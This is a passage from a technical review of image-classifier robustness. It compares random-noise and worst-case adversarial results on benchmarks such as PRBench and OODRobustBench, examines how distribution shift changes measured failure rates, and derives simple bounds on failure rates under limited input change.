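Suppose a classifier has 3,072 features instead of one, averages them, and switches classes when the average passes 0.6946, and that the averages of its inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 can shift the average by 0.05 by moving every feature in the same direction, so the classifier is still locally robust at 90 percent of inputs. If each feature instead changes by its own random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by only about 0.0005. The predicted class then stays the same for 99.96 percent of disturbed inputs,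 compared with 97.5 percent when there was one feature.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of Classifiers*, proved a general result of this kind for straight-line distance. If the decision boundary is flat, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest successful one, where $d$ is the number of features. The result holds approximately when the boundary curves only slightly. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. If an input lies 0.1 from a flat boundary, a move of 0.5 is five times the distance an attacker would need. In a random direction, that move crosses the boundary half the time when there is one feature, but less than once in $10^{28}$ tries when there are 3,072.

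A low failure rate under random noise is therefore weak evidence about attacks, and it may also be weak evidence about other random disturbances. In the averaging example, suppose one random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 shifts all the features together, much as a change in lighting brightens or darkens a whole photograph. Each feature taken alone varies as it did before, but the changes are no longer independent, so they don't cancel in the average. The answer now changes 2.5 percent of the time, which is 60 times the earlier failure rate.

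### Random and worst-case results for the same networks

Trained networks show the same gap. The PRBench leaderboard covers 229 networks on seven image collections. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In PGD training, the network learns from images that an attack has perturbed. AT-PR is a variant. For each training image, it uses the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of other adversarial examples. The random perturbations are uniform and independent for each colour value. All figures are percentages.

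| Training | Correct without perturbation | Correct under AutoAttack, 8/255 | Stay correct under random noise, 8/255 | Stay correct under random noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| With uniform noise | 94.2 | 0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0 | 98.7 | 68.3 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, an attack can fool the ordinary network on every image, while random noise of the same size changes a correct answer less than 3 percent of the time. Training with random noise improves robustness to noise but gives no protection against AutoAttack. PGD training helps against both noise and attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random perturbations comes "for free" with training against attacks. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate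 methods to achieve it.

The last two columns, however, cover only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation, while the AutoAttack column covers all test images. The PGD-trained network classifies fewer images correctly to begin with, so its noise scores leave out more images. Multiplying each noise score by the accuracy without perturbation gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added. At 8/255, this share is 92.6 percent for the ordinary network, 93.3 percent for the one trained with uniform noise and 83.5 percent for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, nearly four times the radius, the shares are 44.6, 66.4 and 79.5 percent, so the PGD-trained network goes from last to first.

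Someone who expects only faint noise would therefore do better with the ordinary network than with the PGD-trained one, although the published scores suggest the opposite. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do report that training against attacks reduces ordinary accuracy. They also defend leaving out misclassified images, arguing that a network which reliably gives the wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is a good reason not to count such images as successes, but it is equally consistent with counting them as failures, as robust accuracy does.

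The inconsistency also affects how to read their comparison of training and test images. For the PGD-trained network, they report that robustness to random noise at 8/255 is 11.4 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Adding this to the test score of 99.6 percent gives 111 percent, so the two figures can't have been calculated on the same basis. The difference would make sense if it were calculated over all images, including misclassified ones. Under PGD attacks, the corresponding difference is 25 points. Either way, a developer who measures robustness on the training data will greatly overestimate it.

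Another method makes the choice between the two kinds of robustness more explicit. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate adversarial examples with a random process that favours small perturbations and high losses, then give less weight to the examples with the most extreme losses. They justify this with a lower limit on the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct. They write the limit in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to

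$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under random perturbations}}{\text{lowest loss at which an error can occur}}.$$

The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The classifier can make an error only if that probability is at most one half, so the denominator is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the average loss under random perturbations is 0.07, the probability of a correct answer is at least about 90 percent.

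This is too weak to establish that failures are rare. Proving a failure rate below 0.1 percent this way would require an average loss below about 0.0007, unless errors occur only at much higher losses. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also describe the method as theoretically guaranteed to improve robustness to random perturbations. Raising a lower limit doesn't guarantee that, because the true probability can fall while the lower limit rises.

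Their measurements are more persuasive. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared the new method with PGD training. Under random perturbations of size 0.2, 80.6 percent of answers stayed correct with the new method, compared with 77.0 percent with PGD training. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the new method's accuracy was 32.5 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a larger network with the new method did 8 points better under random perturbations of size 0.2 and 7 points worse under attack. At size 0.1, the new method beat its best rival by less than half a point in every comparison, and the results have no error margins, so the advantage there may be due to chance.

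Training for one requirement can therefore make a network worse at the other. Whether a gain of less than 4 points under strong noise justifies a loss of 13 points under attack depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the system.

Independent noise on each pixel is also a milder test than the distortions that cameras and microscopes produce. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They disturbed the images with blur, changes of colour and brightness, and similar faults. The ResNet-18 classified 90.7 percent of the undisturbed images correctly. Its robustness score was 77 percent under changes in colour saturation, 66 percent for out-of-focus images and 40 percent under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on undisturbed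 images and scored 6 points higher for out-of-focus images, but only half a point higher under motion blur.

These scores are much lower than those for noise on CIFAR-10. One plausible reason is that blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so the changes don't cancel as independent noise does. But the two studies also used different images and classes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbance. The chance of a correct answer in a hospital would depend on how often slides come out blurred and how badly, so it can't be read from the 40 percent figure. The study took its disturbances from general computer vision, not from records of faults in pathology equipment.

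### When nobody knows the perturbation distribution

Every figure for random perturbations depends on the assumed perturbation distribution, and the choice can change the result greatly. PRBench tests the same networks with three kinds of noise, all limited to the same radius. At a radius of 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 47 percent of its correct answers under uniform noise, 31 percent under Gaussian noise and 30 percent under Laplace noise. The PGD-trained network was less sensitive, keeping 95, 92 and 91 percent. In most applications, nobody has measured which of these distributions, if any, resembles the disturbances that will occur.

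Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose to replace the single assumed distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of permitted ones and to report the lowest result over the set:

$$\inf_{\mathcal{R} \in \mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\big[\, f(x + r) = y \,\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If the real distribution belongs to the set, the true probability can't be lower than this. The result also lies between the two older measures. It can't exceed the figure for any single distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than the worst-case result, since a random perturbation is never more harmful than the worst one.

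If the set contains every distribution within the radius, the new measure is the same as the worst-case one, because one of those distributions always produces the most harmful perturbation. The measure is therefore useful only if the set excludes such distributions, so the tester must decide which distributions to exclude instead of which one to assume. This is still an improvement when the tester knows something general about the perturbations, such as that they are smooth or that they don't depend on what the picture shows.

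To estimate the lowest result, Wang and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a second, small network to find a harmful distribution. This network produces a mixture of several normal distributions, each of which could represent one kind of disturbance. Describing how thousands of colour values vary together would take too many parameters, so the mixture generates a much smaller pattern, which the method enlarges to image size and keeps within the permitted radius. Training adjusts the mixture so that random draws from it lower the correct class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The method then draws perturbations from the trained mixture and counts how many test images the classifier still labels correctly.

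The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on three image datasets at an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255, twice the usual radius. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All figures are percentages of the images that the network classified correctly without a perturbation.

| Collection | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 0.00 |
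| CIFAR-100 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 58.7 | 0.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.2 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 0.00 |

The learned distribution raised the failure rate on CIFAR-10 from about 3 percent under uniform noise to 24 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, the rate rose from 5 to 47 percent. Tests with uniform noise can therefore greatly overstate robustness even when there is no attacker, provided that disturbances like the learned ones could occur. It isn't obvious that they could, because training selected them for being harmful, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with the noise of any real sensor. The gap in percentage points is also smaller at a smaller radius. At 8/255, the highest failure rate they found for the CIFAR-10 network was 13.5 percent, against 0.7 percent under uniform noise.

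Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is more conservative than a figure for uniform or Gaussian noise, but it can still be too high. The search covers only mixtures of seven normal distributions, and the rest of the permitted set may contain a lower result, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The search may also miss the most harmful mixture among those it covers.

The paper's own results show that the search does fail. The paper proves that letting the distribution depend on the image cannot raise the minimum, because such a distribution can also ignore the image. For the CIFAR-10 network at 16/255, however, the search found 73.3 percent for distributions that ignore the image and 84.2 percent for those that depend on it, so the second search must have missed distributions at least as harmful as the ones the first had found. Distributions that depended only on the correct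 label gave 64.9 percent, 11 points below the 76.3 percent in the table, which comes from distributions that could use both the image and the label. These figures conflict with the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence "consistently leads to more conservative" values.

The estimate also depends on which network supplies the image features that guide the search. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the lowest value the search found was 86.8 percent with the classifier's own features and 80.1 percent with those of the smaller ResNet-18. The classifier and the radius were the same both times, so the higher figure can't have been the minimum, and the lower one may not be either. A tester can report such a number as the worst result found so far, as with an attack, but not as a guaranteed minimum.

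Other groups have not yet tested these findings. Khastgir and Zhao co-wrote PRBench, both 2026 studies of trained networks, and the work on unknown distributions, and the medical study uses PRBench's procedure. The large gap between random and worst-case results follows from the geometry that Fawzi and colleagues described, so it doesn't depend on Khastgir and Zhao's work. The ranking of training methods does depend on it, and could change with a different choice of noise or a different rule for counting misclassified images.

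## What happens to the measured figure when the inputs change

A failure rate measured on a test set is an average over the inputs in that set. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the classifier isn't locally robust at $x$ and 0 if it is, and let $p(x)$ be the density with which inputs arrive. The failure rate is then

$$\int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The classifier and the radius determine $F$, while $p$ depends on where people use the classifier and what they feed into it. The failure rate can therefore change a great deal even if the classifier stays the same.

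In the one-feature example with a radius of 0.05, $F$ is 1 between about 0.645 and 0.745 and 0 everywhere else. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that band contains 10 percent of them. If they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, it contains 50 percent. The rate of changed answers under random disturbances of up to 0.05 also rises fivefold, from 2.5 to 12.5 percent. A change in the inputs can also make the classifier look better, since both percentages are zero if all inputs lie between 0 and 0.5.

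New inputs often join the old ones instead of replacing them. If 10 percent of inputs from the full range are non-robust and 50 percent of those between 0.6 and 0.8 are, then drawing a quarter of the inputs from the narrower range and the rest from the full range makes the non-robust share $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 50 = 20$ percent. The figure also changes with the mix of classes. A classifier that is robust on 99 percent of cats and 90 percent of dogs is robust on 94.5 percent of an equal mix, but on 90.9 percent if nine animals in ten are dogs.

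For photographs, nobody knows where the non-robust band lies, so researchers have to measure the effect on new data.

### Which changes break which requirement

The calculations above change only which inputs arrive. That change can make a classifier fail a probabilistic requirement it used to meet, because the requirement's probability refers to the old input distribution. A worst-case requirement that was met before is still met, but a classifier that meets it by abstaining near its boundary may have to refuse many more inputs.

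The disturbances can change while the inputs stay the same. If the input is 0.73 and a sensor adds a random error between −0.05 and 0.05, the classifier's answer changes about 15 percent of the time. If a fault makes the sensor always read low, with an error between −0.05 and 0, the answer changes 29 percent of the time. This change breaks a requirement about random perturbations but does not affect a worst-case requirement at a radius of 0.05, because 0.73 already fails it. The worst-case requirement stops being informative only when the disturbances exceed the radius or take a form that the chosen distance measures badly, such as a rotated photograph.

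Some noise figures depend on the distributions of both the input and the noise. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, for example, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) draw both at random, so a change in either distribution can alter the result.

The correct label can change too. Suppose a bank grants loans to applicants who score above 0.6946, the same score at which the classifier switches from "reject" to "approve", and then raises its cut-off to 0.8. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier is now wrong about 10.5 percent of applicants. Its answers haven't changed, so a requirement that only compares its answers for similar applicants is unaffected. Robust accuracy, which also requires the correct label, falls from 90 to 84.5 percent at a radius of 0.05.

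Published work often uses one term for several of these changes. *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial examples as "worst-case distribution shifts", which puts a chosen disturbance in the same category as a new population of photographs. Fog is ambiguous because its role depends on the requirement. It is the disturbance if the requirement compares a clear photograph with a foggy one, but part of the input if the requirement is that small changes to a foggy photograph don't alter its label. The same network can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

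### When the disturbances differ from the assumed ones

Recent tests of probabilistic robustness vary the noise and keep the images the same. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise. When they tested it at a radius of 0.12, the network kept 70.5 percent of its correct answers under uniform noise, 49.3 percent under Gaussian noise and 48.1 percent under Laplace noise. A developer who used uniform noise for both training and testing would report a failure rate of about 30 percent, but the rate under Gaussian noise within the same limit is about 51 percent. At a radius of 0.03, all three scores were between 98.6 and 99.2 percent, so the mismatch matters much less when the noise is faint.

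Stronger disturbances cause more failures. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to find harmful noise distributions, then applied one learned distribution to a CIFAR-10 network at four strengths. The failure rate at least doubled each time the permitted strength doubled, rising from 3 percent at 4/255 to 9 percent at 8/255, 24 percent at 16/255 and 48 percent at 32/255.

A different noise distribution can also change which network looks best. Under uniform noise at 16/255, the ResNet-18 kept 97.2 percent of its correct answers and the larger ResNet-50 kept 94.9 percent. Under the most harmful distributions that Wang and colleagues found using one common set of image features, the ResNet-50 did better, keeping 80.1 percent while the ResNet-18 kept 76.3 percent. These are only the lowest values their search reached, so the order under the worst permitted distribution is uncertain. Still,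 a developer who chose between the two networks using uniform noise could not be sure of having picked the better one for other noise.

Attacks can also change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested networks against six attacks that differed from the one used in training. Two still used $l_p$ distances, but with a larger radius or a different norm. The other four altered colours, moved parts of the image slightly, or limited the change by a measure of perceived similarity. Average robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand $l_\infty$ changes, and by 42 points for those trained to withstand changes measured by $l_2$ (straight-line) distance.

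One network with 70.7 percent robust accuracy under the familiar attack scored only 35.8 percent on average under the new ones. Another fell much less, from 53.8 to 46.2 percent. Results at a radius of 8/255 predicted results at 12/255 fairly well, but they had almost no relation to robustness against the attack that moved parts of the image. A proof that covers every change up to 8/255 remains correct but doesn't cover the new changes.

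### Robust accuracy on shifted images

The most direct test of the worry about distribution shift is to measure robust accuracy on different images with the same attack and radius. OODRobustBench does this for 706 networks, most of them trained to withstand attacks. Of the 706, 187 came from earlier published work. The benchmark's roughly 60,700 evaluations cover 23 changes in the images and the six unfamiliar attacks.

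Eight of the changes use separately collected images with the same classes, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. These include ordinary photographs and artistic renditions. The other 15 are artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. Li and colleagues attacked every image after the change, so a classifier had to label a foggy photograph correctly under further small perturbations. They used a faster attack than AutoAttack and checked that the two gave similar results.

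When the inputs shifted, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against $l_\infty$ changes, 20 points for those trained against $l_2$ changes, and 27 points for the ImageNet networks. Some shifts caused much larger drops. In the first group, robust accuracy fell by 30 points under fog, 32 under reduced contrast, and 38 on artistic renditions.

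The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, each labelled with the abbreviation of its training method. The last two columns give robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted | Correct images that resist attack, original | Correct images that resist attack, shifted |
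|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 69.1 | 50.6 |
| AWP | 88.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 52.0 | 39.0 |

Robust accuracy falls partly because the networks misclassify more shifted images before any attack. The last two columns exclude those images, and a large fall remains. For BDM, the attack succeeded on 24 percent of correctly classified original images and 42 percent of correctly classified shifted ones. One would expect this increase if the shift moves images closer to the decision boundary, as in the one-feature example. The measure still leaves out images that a network labels wrongly but consistently, which count as locally robust under the definition that ignores correctness.

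Li and colleagues write that networks with higher original robustness lose more under shift. The table's top and bottom rows fit this claim in percentage points, with BDM losing 26 and FBF losing 18. But BDM loses a smaller proportion of its original score, 37 percent compared with 42 percent for FBF. BDM also scores higher than FBF on both the original and the shifted images, so the finding is no reason to prefer FBF.

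Testing on the original images can also miss a weakness in a network. HAT and AWP have almost the same robust accuracy on the original test set, but HAT's fell by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9 points across networks.

The average for shifted images depends on how much weight each change gets. Li and colleagues give half the weight to separately collected images and half to corrupted images, averaging the corruptions over all five severities. Someone deploying a roadside camera where dense fog is common needs the result for dense fog, not just this average. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) criticises an earlier benchmark of image corruptions for not analysing each severity separately, and the same criticism applies to this average.

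### Accuracy on new photographs

Gupta and colleagues support their claim about distribution shift with a different kind of evidence. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary networks, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data.

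The synthetic conditions altered existing images with noise, blur, simulated weather, changes of artistic style and attacks. The seven natural ones used unmodified images, such as a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original (ImageNetV2), objects photographed against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles (ObjectNet), and video frames. People had checked the labels, and in an earlier experiment people classified the original ImageNet images and the ImageNetV2 images about equally well. If a network is less accurate on ImageNetV2, it is therefore unlikely to be simply because the new images are harder to recognise.

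To judge a robustness method fairly, Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from accuracy. A more accurate network usually does better on shifted images too, even if nobody designed it to be robust. They therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the original ones. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

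$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the original images to 75 percent on the shifted ones, and another's falls from 90 to 76 percent. If ordinary networks with the same original scores usually reach 68 and 78 percent on the shifted images, the first network has an effective robustness of 7 points and the second has −2, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on those images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a robustness method is added to a given network. A useful method should have a positive value on both measures.

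Few methods did better than the curve predicted. On ImageNetV2, the best results came from training on far more data, but the gains were small. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points, where the curve predicted 8.6. Another trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted.

Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. Among the networks outside the ordinary group, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For attacks, it was −0.05, or effectively zero. Taori and colleagues mention a similar result for text by Belinkov and Bisk, who compared artificial and natural substitutions of single words and found that robustness to one only partly carried over to the other.

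A provider therefore can't rely on tests with artificial noise to cover natural shifts, but there are exceptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one network trained against attacks was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. ObjectNet results went the other way. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 networks trained against attacks with ordinary ones, and found that those trained against attacks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. It attributes this to greater reliance on misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. There was no such extra loss on corrupted ImageNet images, where those cues remain.

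These results all concern accuracy, whereas the probabilistic requirement is about whether similar inputs get the same answer. A classifier can be accurate on shifted images and have almost no robustness. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which at the time ranked first on a public leaderboard for corrupted images. It classified 83.5 percent of their shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than any network in the table above, but its robust accuracy on them was 0.5 percent. The findings of Taori and colleagues therefore support the claim by Gupta and colleagues only indirectly, because they show only that accuracy falls when the images change. OODRobustBench shows that robust accuracy falls too.

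Taori and colleagues come closest to a same-answer test with video. They take a video frame and up to ten frames on either side of it, and count the network as correct only if it labels all of them correctly. The frames look alike to a person, so this resembles a worst-case test with natural disturbances. Networks trained against attacks beat the prediction on the two video collections by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But they started from lower accuracy, and the ordinary networks still had higher accuracy on the first collection. The test also counts a network as wrong if it gives the same incorrect label to every frame, so it doesn't measure agreement alone.

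### Measuring agreement under shift

Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that accuracy is the wrong measure of robustness because it would penalise a classifier that always returns the same class, even though no shift can change its answer. They propose a score that needs no labels and depends only on whether the classifier responds consistently to two versions of each input.

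Suppose there are $N$ pairs of inputs and $K$ classes. For pair $i$, the classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p'_i(k)$ on one version and $p''_i(k)$ on the other. Their score, called posterior agreement, simplifies to

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\ \left[\, \ln K + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} p'_i(k)\,p''_i(k) \,\right].$$

The inner sum is the probability that two classes drawn at random, one from each set of probabilities, are the same. The number $\beta$, which is unrelated to the curve used by Taori and colleagues, makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter. Sharpening raises the score for pairs that agree but lowers it for pairs that don't, so the best value of $\beta$ depends on how common disagreements are.

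For a two-class classifier that is equally confident in every answer, the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ if every pair agrees. It falls to 0.637 if 1 percent of pairs disagree, to 0.131 if a quarter do, and to zero if half do. The first few disagreements therefore lower the score disproportionately, which is consistent with Carvalho and colleagues' report that the score detects a shift even when few inputs are affected.

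This score comes closer to the probabilistic requirement than accuracy does, but it requires paired inputs. A tester can photograph the same object in good and bad light, but a photograph of a different object taken in another country has no counterpart in the original test set. Testers also have to read the score alongside accuracy, because a confident classifier that always returns the same class would get the highest possible score.

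### How predictable the change is

A fall in performance would matter less if the provider could predict it. If every network that scores 70 percent on the original images scores about 44 percent in fog, the provider can plan for 44. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) supports using ordinary accuracy to make such predictions. Across about 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations, it finds a strong correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a shifted one. However, it leaves out the video tests used by Taori and colleagues, which came closest to measuring whether similar inputs get the same answer, on the grounds that they are "somewhat adversarial in nature".

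Robust accuracy shows a similar pattern. Croce and colleagues found a linear relation in RobustBench, but according to the OODRobustBench website, their analysis covered only 39 networks and three shifts. With far more networks, Li and colleagues found that a straight line explains over 90 percent of the differences in robust accuracy under most image shifts. This was not guaranteed, because accuracy and robustness often trade off against each other. In the table above, FBF and BDM differ by 27.4 points on the original images and 19.1 points on the shifted ones, so each point gained on the original test corresponds to about 0.7 points under shift.

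Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical network with 100 percent robust accuracy on the original images. Its predicted robust accuracy on shifted images is 66 percent for CIFAR-10 with $l_\infty$ changes, 71 percent for CIFAR-10 with straight-line changes, and 43 percent for ImageNet. They conclude that current training methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift. This warning is reasonable, but the figures are not firm limits. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network trained against $l_\infty$ changes reached about 71 percent robust accuracy on the original images, so there are no data for that line above this level.

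The relation is also much weaker for some changes, including noise, fog, reduced contrast and artistic renditions. It became weaker still for these changes when Li and colleagues left out the weaker networks. The networks that depart from the line are mostly the strong ones, which a provider is most likely to use. A network's ordinary accuracy can't be used in place of its robust accuracy either, because on CIFAR-10 it had no clear relation to robust accuracy under shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that, for ordinary performance, models that score better on the original data sometimes do worse on the shifted data.

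A line fitted to one group of models may not fit another. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, had seemed to lose unusually little accuracy under shift. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) predicts shifted accuracy from several original test sets instead of one, to allow for differences in training data. On this measure, CLIP has no advantage over standard image classifiers. The paper also notes that images which are unusual for a classifier trained on ImageNet may not be unusual for a model trained on web data. Whether a test set counts as shifted therefore depends on the model's training data, and it can be hard to establish what a large web collection contains.

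Some test sets are hard only for particular models. Researchers built ImageNet-A by keeping photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than the ResNet-50 got almost none of them right, while among stronger networks each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Similarly, on SWAG, a text test filtered in the same way, the best model at publication scored 59 percent and a human expert 85 percent. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86 percent. A low score on such a test partly reflects how people chose the examples, so it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a different classifier will lose in use.

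Even where the line fits well, estimating it normally requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution. Li and colleagues found that labels may not always be necessary. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on attacked images, and for the two changes they tried, agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the attacked ones almost perfectly. Earlier work had used the same pattern to estimate accuracy without labels, but the method still needs the shifted images.

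An offline requirement has to be checked before anyone has seen the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A provider who expects fog can collect or simulate foggy images, fit a line and adjust the promised figure. If the change is unexpected, there are no images to fit a line to, and the original score alone doesn't show how far robustness will fall. To give a guarantee in that case, the provider has to limit in advance how far the input distribution may move.

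## Guarantees that allow for a limited change in the inputs

If the inputs can change only by a limited amount, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit is more or less useful depending on how one measures the change.

### Two simple bounds

Let $u(x)$ be the density of the old inputs and $v(x)$ the density of the new ones. Let $F$ now stand for the set of inputs where the classifier isn't locally robust, and let $p$ be the share of old inputs in that set. The total variation distance $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs $A$:

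$$t = \max_A \big|\Pr_{\text{new}}[A] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[A]\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |v(x) - u(x)|\,dx.$$

Since $F$ is one of these sets, its probability can rise by at most $t$. The new failure rate is therefore at most $p + t$.

Another way is to limit the factor by which any input becomes more likely. If $v(x) \le c\,u(x)$ for every input, then

$$\int_F v(x)\,dx \ \le\ c\int_F u(x)\,dx = c\,p.$$

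In the one-feature example with a radius of 0.05, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the non-robust band is 0.1 wide, so it contains 10 percent of them. Suppose 90 percent of the inputs in use still come from that distribution and the other 10 percent are spread evenly over the band. The density is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ inside the band and 0.9 outside it, so $c = 1.9$ and $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.09$. The first bound gives $10 + 9 = 19$ percent and the second gives $1.9 \times 10 = 19$ percent. The true rate is also 19 percent, with 9 percent from the original distribution and 10 percent from the inputs added to the band.

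Both bounds are exact here because every added input is a failure. If the added inputs lay between 0 and 0.1 instead, $t$ and $c$ would be the same and both bounds would still be 19 percent, but the true rate would be 9 percent.

The two bounds can also differ widely. If all inputs are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, each input in that range becomes five times as likely. The second bound then gives 50 percent, which is again the true rate. The total variation distance is 0.8, so the first bound gives 90 percent.

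The first bound allows very little change in the inputs when the requirement is strict. Suppose a provider measures a failure rate of 0.1 percent and has promised to keep it below 0.2 percent. The total variation distance can then be at most 0.001, so the whole allowance would be used up if one input in every thousand were of a new kind. Real changes can be hundreds of times larger. For example, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 30 percentage points in fog, so the distance between the clear and foggy images must be at least 0.3.

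The second bound is better for rare failures, because it allows $c = 2$ in the same situation. Even if half of the old inputs disappeared and the other half became twice as likely, which is a total variation distance of 0.5, the failure rate would still be at most 0.2 percent.

However, the second bound gives no guarantee if any new inputs are of a kind that the old distribution excluded. If the tests included no night photographs, $c$ is infinite even when only one new input in a million is a night photograph. A provider can combine the two bounds by allowing a share $s$ of new inputs from outside the old distribution and a factor $c$ for all others, which limits the failure rate to $cp + s$. With $p$ at 0.1 percent, $c$ at 1.5 and $s$ at 0.05 percent, the limit is 0.2 percent.

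Allowing for change also requires more testing. To promise a failure rate below 0.1 percent even if some inputs become twice as likely, the provider must first show a rate below 0.05 percent. At 95 percent confidence, that takes about 5,990 tests without a failure instead of 2,995.

### When every input moves slightly

Total variation distance does not measure how close the new inputs are to the old ones. Suppose the old inputs are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and a sensor fault adds only 0.001 to each. None of the new values occurred before, so $t$ is 1 and $c$ is infinite.

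*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones, so it is 0.001 in the sensor example.

A small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit the failure rate of an ordinary classifier, because inputs beside the decision boundary can cross it with a tiny move. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a random disturbance to each input and classify the result. Two nearby inputs then produce nearly the same distribution of disturbed inputs, so the classifier is correct on both with nearly the same probability. Let $\psi(d)$ be a limit on the total variation distance between the disturbed versions of two inputs that are $d$ apart. If the inputs move by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\epsilon_W$, then

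$$|\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}| \le \psi(\epsilon_W).$$

The proof pairs each old input with the new input it moves to. If the two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their probabilities of a correct answer differ by at most $\psi(d)$. The function $\psi$ must be concave, meaning it never gets steeper as $d$ grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

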